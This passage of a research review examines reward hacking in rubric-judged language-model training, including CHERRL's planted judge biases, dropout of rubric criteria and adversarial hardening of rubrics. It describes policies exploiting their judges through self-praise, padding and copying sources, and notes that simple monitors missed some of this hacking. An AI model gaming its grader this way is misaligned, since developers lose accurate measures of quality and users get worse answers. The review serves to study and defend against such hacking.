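Mahmoud and colleagues suggested changing the weights as a next step, and Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried it in *Eat Your Precision*. They trained the same small model on the same medical prompts, with a newer judge. With the ordinary rubric reward, GPT-5.4 chose the trained policy's answers over the original model's only 3.1 per cent of the time. In one example, when a person asked whether allergies cause coughing, the policy answered, signed off as Qwen, and then answered again at greater length several times.

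Raising the weights of the absence-based criteria increased the win rate only to 8.5 per cent. Adding two general criteria to every rubric, one against unnecessary material and one against false statements, increased it to 4.3 per cent. These small gains suggest that too little weight on absence was not the whole problem. The yes-or-no penalty may explain part of the failure, since a policy gains nothing by removing one false sentence from an answer that contains eight.

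Ryu and colleagues then judged each sentence separately. Their reward combines coverage $C$, the weighted share of criteria the answer meets, with precision $P$, the share of its sentences that are both correct and necessary for meeting the rubric. In its simplest form,

$$R = \frac{2PC}{P + C}$$

Suppose an answer has ten sentences, of which four are correct and necessary, and meets 80 per cent of the rubric by weight. The ordinary reward is 0.8, but the new reward is $2 \times 0.4 \times 0.8 / 1.2 = 0.53$. If the policy deletes five of the other six sentences without losing coverage, precision and the new reward both rise to 0.8.

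After the researchers added a penalty, the win rate rose to 68.0 per cent, the average answer shrank from 9,195 characters to 3,533, and coverage fell by about three percentage points. This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that missing penalties had caused much of the decline. The test was still not fully independent, because GPT-5.4 was instructed to value correctness and concision when comparing answers, and these are close to what the new reward had trained the policy to provide.

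### How far to trust a comparison without a rubric

Calling these comparisons "rubric-free" is slightly misleading. The judges had no criteria written for the particular question, but Mahmoud and colleagues gave them five general qualities to rate and told them to count false claims. They also said that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, accurate answer. That last instruction describes fairly well how the trained policy went wrong, and it probably made the judges harsher than if they had only been asked to pick the better answer.

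The correctness scale also counts errors instead of measuring the error rate. An answer with one or two wrong claims gets a 5, and an answer with three or four gets a 3. If one claim in 20 is false, an answer with 20 claims contains one error and gets a 5, while an answer with 60 claims contains three and gets a 3. A patient may well be worse off with three false claims than with one, but a lower rating doesn't show that the policy's error rate had risen.

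The wording of the instructions can reverse a result. Ryu and colleagues trained another policy with precision criteria written in advance for each prompt. This policy beat the original model in 20.7 per cent of comparisons with the instructions from Mahmoud and colleagues, and in 88.6 per cent with instructions from an earlier paper by Rezaei and colleagues. Ryu and colleagues didn't try the Rezaei instructions on the policy trained with the ordinary reward, so it is unclear whether the original model would still have beaten that policy.

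Biases towards an answer's position and length are less of a concern here. Mahmoud and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and averaged the ratings, and a preference for length would have helped the trained policy, whose answers lost. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that judges of medical answers ranked their own answers about 1.2 places higher than other judges did, with or without a rubric. That bias should matter little here, because both sets of answers came from a Qwen model and the panel had no Qwen judges.

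It is less clear whether pairwise comparison or rubric scoring comes closer to human opinion. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had lawyers assess answers that language models had written for 30 legal tasks, at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers' pairwise comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, while their rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.150. Language-model graders showed the same pattern. But *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, points out that the researchers created the three levels by prompting, which made an answer better or worse in every respect at once. Real answers more often differ in which issues they cover, which rubrics are designed to detect.

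*From Relevance to Utility* (2026) tested how often a model's scores for sets of web search results matched human preferences, using 2,000 pairs. The two agreed 68.7 per cent of the time without a rubric and 79.3 per cent with one. When the researchers removed the rubric's negative criteria, which described what to avoid, agreement fell to 72.8 per cent, so most of the rubric's advantage depended on those criteria.

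## How policies discover what a judge rewards, and changing the rubric in response, 2026

A police commander knows which figure his superiors will ask about, and a hospital can look up the price of each diagnosis. A policy in training normally sees neither the rubric nor the judge's instructions, but it can still come to exploit them because its answers vary, even if it has no knowledge of the judge and no intent to deceive. Suppose it writes 16 answers to the question about ibuprofen, and one ends with "This covers everything you need to know." If the judge scores that answer a little higher than the rest, training makes the closing sentence a little more likely, on this prompt and on similar ones. The sentence then appears in more answers, which gives training more chances to reward it.

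A simple model shows how fast this happens. Let $p$ be the share of answers that contain some feature, $\bar r_1$ their average reward, and $\bar r_0$ the average reward of the other answers. In the most basic form of reward training, each update changes the log-odds of the feature, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, in proportion to

$$p\,(1-p)\,(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0)$$

A rare feature spreads slowly at first. When it appears in 1 per cent of answers, $p(1-p)$ is about 0.01, but at 50 per cent it is 0.25, so the same advantage in reward pushes about 25 times as hard. If only one answer in 1,000 contains the feature, fewer than 2 per cent of groups of 16 answers will include even one example. Reward hacking can therefore seem to arrive suddenly after hundreds of quiet steps. (GRPO's rescaling of rewards changes the speeds but not the general pattern.)

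The difference in reward between answers with and without a feature also reflects whatever else tends to accompany that feature. If the judge rewards careful answers, and those answers often end with an offer of further help, training will favour such offers even if the judge ignores them.

A new police officer could learn what his sergeant accepts much as a policy learns what a judge rewards. If the sergeant keeps returning reports marked "burglary" and accepts those marked "theft", the officer may start to write "theft" without hearing of any target. But an officer who knows the target can change what he writes the same day, whereas a policy must first produce a feature the judge rewards by chance. Investigators in Washington had to ask what officers knew when they changed a classification. For a policy, the useful evidence is which features became more common and whether the answers improved.

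### Biases added on purpose

In June 2026 Wang and colleagues released CHERRL, the training environment in which they add a known bonus to an ordinary judge's score. The ordinary judge marked each answer from 0 to 1, and a second judge added 0.5 if it found the chosen feature. The policy was Qwen3-4B, and both judges were the larger Qwen3.5-27B. The researchers used two sets of prompts, HealthBench and VerInstruct (detailed instructions to follow), and tried four biases on each, one at a time: particular words, a warm tone, self-praise and a fixed format.

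To date the start of hacking, they looked for the first step at which two things were true. The bonus had to be raising the average score noticeably, and the feature had to be common among the top-scoring answers. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most frequent result. Six of the eight runs produced hacking:

| Prompts | Bias | Start of hacking, in steps | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
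|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Warm tone | None seen | | |
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| HealthBench | Fixed format | None seen | | |

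The odds ratio measures how closely the feature went with real success in the first 60 steps, where success means a score above 0.5 from the ordinary judge:

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{\text{odds of the feature among successful answers}}{\text{odds of the feature among unsuccessful answers}}$$

If 20 of 100 successful answers contain the feature, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 10 of 100 unsuccessful answers contain it, the odds are 10 to 90, or about 0.11, and the odds ratio is 2.25. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful answers, as self-praise was.

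On both sets of prompts, hacking started later when the odds ratio was lower. The simple model predicts this because a feature that usually accompanies worse answers loses part of its bonus. There were only three runs on each set, but a random order would match the prediction on both sets only one time in 36. The pattern does not hold across the sets, however. The highest ratio of all was for particular words on VerInstruct, yet hacking started later there than it did for either words or tone on HealthBench. The ratio also depends on the period measured. For the fixed format, it was 1.01 over the first 30 steps and 0.86 over the first 60.

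A feature's rarity and the size of its reward must also affect whether and when hacking starts. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two runs without hacking involved features too rare for the policy to find in time. With the word bias on HealthBench, a bonus of 0.3 delayed the start of hacking from step 91 to step 133, and a bonus of 1.0 brought it forward to step 70.

Once hacking had started, most features spread quickly, but the fixed format did not. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to write in that format, it succeeded only 66 per cent of the time, compared with at least 95 per cent for the other features. Policies may therefore take longer to exploit features that are hard to produce, though only one run supports this.

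The hacked policies did worse on later tests than policies trained with the ordinary judge:

| Training | IFBench score after training on VerInstruct | HealthBench score after training on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Ordinary judge | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bias towards particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bias towards a fixed format | 27.3 | |
| Bias towards a warm tone | | 43.2 |
| Bias towards self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

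Self-praise took the longest to appear but did the most damage. The other two hacked policies on HealthBench still scored slightly better than the original model, so a developer who compared them only with that model would have seen an improvement. Arena-Hard was even less helpful, giving the self-praising VerInstruct policy 10.5 and the policy trained with the ordinary judge 8.5, perhaps because its judge also rewards self-praise.

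A bonus of 0.5 is half the range of the ordinary score, and natural biases are probably smaller and less consistent. CHERRL therefore shows how a bias can take over training, but not how often this happens. Two of the researchers checked answers from 24 steps, and their scores were reasonably close to the ordinary judge's, differing by 0.095 on average.

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent to find where hacking began in the training logs, without telling it which feature earned the bonus. The agent compared early and late answers, guessed what had changed, then searched the steps between. Its best version missed the reference starting points by a total of 120 steps over the six runs and cost about five cents a run. Simpler monitors that read a fixed sample of answers raised no alarm in three of the runs. Every run in the test contained hacking, so the test can't show how often the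 agent would raise a false alarm. The agent is still a cheap way to review logs; Washington's police department kept logs of its own but never routinely read them.

### Adding criteria as the answers change

A developer can also use the policy's new answers to improve the rubric. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) explains that the best-scoring answers deserve the most attention because training moves the policy towards them. Mistakes in how the rubric ranks these answers therefore affect more and more of what the policy writes, while mistakes in ranking poor answers soon stop mattering. The paper proposes writing each rubric from strong example answers. Those examples don't come from the policy being trained, though, so they may not contain the faults it will develop.

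Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, instead add criteria at every training step. The current policy writes eight answers to a prompt, and a comparison model, either the original policy or the policy from the previous step, writes eight more. Another language model, o3-mini, compares the answers in pairs and lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover. It turns the important ones into weighted criteria, and a further step removes duplicates. The judge then scores the current policy's answers on the old criteria and the new ones, usually about eight.

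The researchers justify this by treating true quality as a weighted sum of many criteria, only some of which are in the rubric. If $g_{\text{true}}$ is the direction in which training would move the policy with the complete list, and $g_{\text{rubric}}$ the direction with the existing rubric, they prove that

$$\lVert g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{rubric}} \rVert \;\le\; c \sum_{\text{missing}} |w_k|$$

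where $c$ depends on the policy and $w_k$ is the weight of a missing criterion. If the missing criteria have a total weight of 10, adding ones worth 6 lowers the limit on the error by 60 per cent. The proof assumes that the judge applies every criterion correctly and that the new criteria really belong on the list.

One of their examples shows how that second assumption can fail. A user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which is wrong because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. Rezaei and colleagues present this added claim as a good quality missing from the rubric, but a criterion that rewarded it would train the policy to repeat the error.

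The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on human-written rubrics, with and without the added criteria. The additions improved results by up to 8 per cent on several public benchmarks and on the researchers' own test prompts. Those prompts had fixed, human-written rubrics with none of the new criteria, so the policy did not score better merely because the test rewarded what o3-mini had added. The method can only detect differences between two models' answers, so if the comparison model is the policy from one step earlier, self-praise may already appear in every answer from both, and o3-mini may not add a criterion against it. In practice, comparing with the previous step's policy worked about as well as comparing with the original policy, or better.

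*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to a model that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. Before training, a language model searched for each question and wrote permanent criteria from what it found. At each training step, GPT-4.1 read all the policy's answers to a question, including its searches, and wrote new criteria. Positive criteria rewarded strengths or useful facts that the rubric had missed, and negative ones penalised bad habits. For example, a policy could score well for accurate citation by copying its sources word for word, so a negative criterion could penalise copying.

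New criteria would soon pile up, so Shao and colleagues deleted any on which all the answers scored the same. Of the rest, they kept a fixed number whose scores varied most. Removing a criterion that every answer meets saves money and doesn't affect how the answers compare. But once no answer copies, a criterion against copying is deleted too, which removes the penalty until GPT-4.1 detects copying again. Ranking by variation may also favour criteria that the judge applies inconsistently.

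Their 8-billion-parameter model's average score on four research benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 65.6 during this training, close to the 64.9 of OpenAI's much larger Deep Research system. The training also included separate rewards for format, searching and citations, so the rise does not isolate the effect of the changing criteria.

### Uncertainty about what will count

Public bodies have sometimes tried to limit gaming by making their monitoring harder to predict. Bevan and Hood argued for this in English hospitals and surgeries, so that managers could not prepare only for the figures they knew an inspector would check. The economists Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer analysed a related idea in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018). In their model, a worker has two tasks and knows which is easier for him, but his employer does not. If he also knows what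 each task pays, he can concentrate on the one that gives him the better return. A risk-averse worker divides his effort more evenly if his employer leaves him unsure which task will pay more.

Opacity isn't always worthwhile, because the employer has to compensate the worker for the added risk. It works best when the employer badly needs both tasks done and the worker has only a weak private preference between them.

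Uncertainty of this kind is different from vague wording. The table below shows three answers to the ibuprofen question, scored out of 10 under three rubrics. The clear rubric gives all 10 points for explaining that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure. The second rubric gives them either for that explanation or for naming paracetamol as an alternative, depending on a coin toss made after the policy has answered. The vague rubric gives 10 points to an answer that "mentions the risks of painkillers".

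| Answer | Clear rubric | Coin toss between two clear criteria | Vague rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the risk to blood pressure | 10 | 10 or 0 | 10 |
| Explains the risk and names paracetamol | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Says that painkillers can affect the body in various ways | 0 | 0 | 10 or 0 |

A vague rubric leaves the judge unsure whether an answer has met the criterion, so an empty remark sometimes earns full marks. When a coin toss decides what will count, an empty remark never earns points, and only a complete answer is certain to earn them.

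On average, the coin toss gives the same reward as a fixed rubric with 5 points for each criterion. The toss has an extra effect on a person who dislikes gambles, but ordinary reward training doesn't make a policy averse to risk. Hiding the rubric also withholds nothing from the policy, which never had access to it. If unpredictability helps in training, it must be by making the reward for a particular trick less consistent.

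Yang, Guo and colleagues tested this in *Rubric Dropout* (August 2026). At each training step, they removed a random share of each prompt's criteria, usually 30 or 50 per cent, but always kept at least three. They scored all 16 answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so that no answer could win just by drawing an easier list. They drew a new subset each time the prompt came up again, and used the full rubric for evaluation.

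Suppose half the answers to a prompt lead the others by 6 points, and each criterion has an even chance of being left out. The variance of the lead is

$$f\,(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2$$

where $f$ is the chance of leaving a criterion out and the sum covers the criteria that make up the lead. If the lead comes from one criterion worth 6 points, the variance is 9. If it comes from six criteria worth 1 point each, the variance is only 1.5. The average lead is 3 points in both cases, so dropout mainly makes the reward for a narrow advantage noisier. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

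GRPO's rescaling may add to the effect, because it turns any difference between the two halves of the group into +1 and −1. Dropout removes the narrow lead half the time, so the leading answers get an average push of 0.5. It removes the broad lead only when it drops all six criteria, which happens one time in 64, so the average push is 0.98. Without dropout, the push would be 1 in both cases. Other differences between the answers would make this contrast smaller. By the same arithmetic, dropout offers little protection against a boast that sways the judge on every criterion at once, or against padding that wins credit on many criteria.

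In the experiments, GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the policies on other prompts every 20 steps. The table gives Claude's average scores between steps 400 and 600, by which time hacking was well under way:

| Policy and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
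| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout never lowered these averages and usually raised them, but it only slowed the decline. The 8B science policies all reached their best scores near step 200. The score then fell by 21.5 points without dropout and by 16.4 with half the criteria dropped. The best scores were similar with and without dropout, so a developer who could stop training at the right moment would gain much less from dropout.

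The medical results are also fragile. The largest medical gain in the table, from the 4B policy with half the criteria dropped, disappeared when the researchers repeated the run. The first run scored 26.2 and the second 23.1, just below the 23.2 without dropout. They repeated no other dropout setting in the table, so the science gains at 8B, though bigger, each come from a single run.

Dropping criteria one at a time works poorly when several of them cover the same thing. One medical rubric, for example, had several criteria about the ages at which children commonly suffer a particular elbow injury. If three equivalent criteria each have an even chance of being dropped, all three will be missing only one time in eight. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group together. They report further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout.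 The 2.8-point gain is for the 4B medical policy and comes from comparing the later runs of each method. In the earlier runs, ordinary dropout scored higher, 26.2 to 25.1.

Yang, Guo and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, a method called POW3R that gives more weight to the criteria on which answers to a prompt differ most. The 8B medical policy's average fell to 27.0, from 28.2 with the ordinary rubric. This is a reason for caution about Shao and colleagues' rule of keeping the criteria with the most variation, since a policy may be learning to game those criteria. However, Shao and colleagues keep writing new criteria, while POW3R only reweights existing ones, and this result comes from a modified version of POW3R.

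Dropout has a drawback when some criteria matter more than others. If training drops half the criteria at each step, a criterion for warning the user to get emergency help counts only about half the time. The researchers suggest never dropping essential criteria but did not test this.

Unpredictability also raises a question of fairness when people are being judged. Two hospitals with identical records could receive different ratings because an inspector chose different measures for each, and the lower-rated hospital could reasonably complain. Hiding the rules also makes it harder for honest staff to follow them. Poor knowledge of the rules already accounted for many of the crimes that English and Welsh police forces failed to record. An inspector can avoid much of this by publishing every rule and choosing at random which files to read. Staff then know what a correct record looks like, but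 not whether anyone will check it. Unequal treatment is not unfair to a policy, but its developer still has to explain what the training rewarded, which is harder when the list of criteria changes at every step.

### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) describes RubricArmor, a method for finding a rubric's gaps before training and keeping the rubric fixed during it. A language model writes a first rubric from the prompt alone, then tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. In one of the paper's examples, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

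For an attack to succeed, a separate judge must give the bad answer full marks. A second check, made without the rubric, must confirm that the claimed fault is present and seriously harms the answer. The model then makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch the fault. The judge marks the bad answer again to confirm that it now fails at least one criterion, and a final review checks that the revision hasn't damaged the valid criteria. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without an accepted change.

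The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. They counted how often the better answer earned the higher score, with half credit for ties:

| How the model produced the rubric | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Wrote it directly from the prompt | 70.1% |
| Revised it after describing possible faults, without writing a bad answer | 71.7% |
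| Revised it after writing an answer that met the criteria, without a deliberate fault | 72.8% |
| Refined it using the method from *Chasing the Tail* | 74.0% |
| Used the full RubricArmor process | 77.1% |

Writing an actual bad answer helped more than asking the model to criticise its own rubric. A fault that the model only describes may not exist, and a criterion added to prevent it can penalise good answers. The rubrics barely grew, from an average of 4.4 criteria to 4.7 on one group of tests, so the improvement came mainly from better criteria. Models that already wrote good rubrics sometimes gained less. On the same tests, GLM-5.1 improved only from 85.4 to 86.3 per cent, while the default model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, improved from 62.1 to 73.6 per cent.

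Yang, Zhang and colleagues then used the rubrics to train three small policies on 2,000 prompts from real conversations. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, often by a small margin. It raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 15.6 to 24.3, compared with 22.8 for the method from *Chasing the Tail*. For Qwen3-4B, the scores were 42.4 with RubricArmor and 41.7 with rubrics written directly from the prompts.

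By default, the same model writes the attacks, confirms the faults, repairs the rubric and reviews the repairs. If it treats a false medical claim as true, it may fail to attack answers that contain the claim, or may add a criterion that requires it. The separate judge that awards the marks can't correct this, because it only applies the rubric it receives. An attack counts only if it earns full marks, so the process can also overlook a trick that raises a poor answer's score from 40 to 70 per cent.

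The researchers describe their evidence on reward hacking as indirect. Their policies kept their lead when the benchmarks corrected for length and style, which suggests that they had not simply learned to write longer or more heavily formatted answers. They also did best on average on the hardest HealthBench questions, which they had not trained on. But these scores come from the end of training, so they don't show whether reward and answer quality had begun to diverge earlier, as they did for Yang, Guo and colleagues after about 240 steps in medicine.
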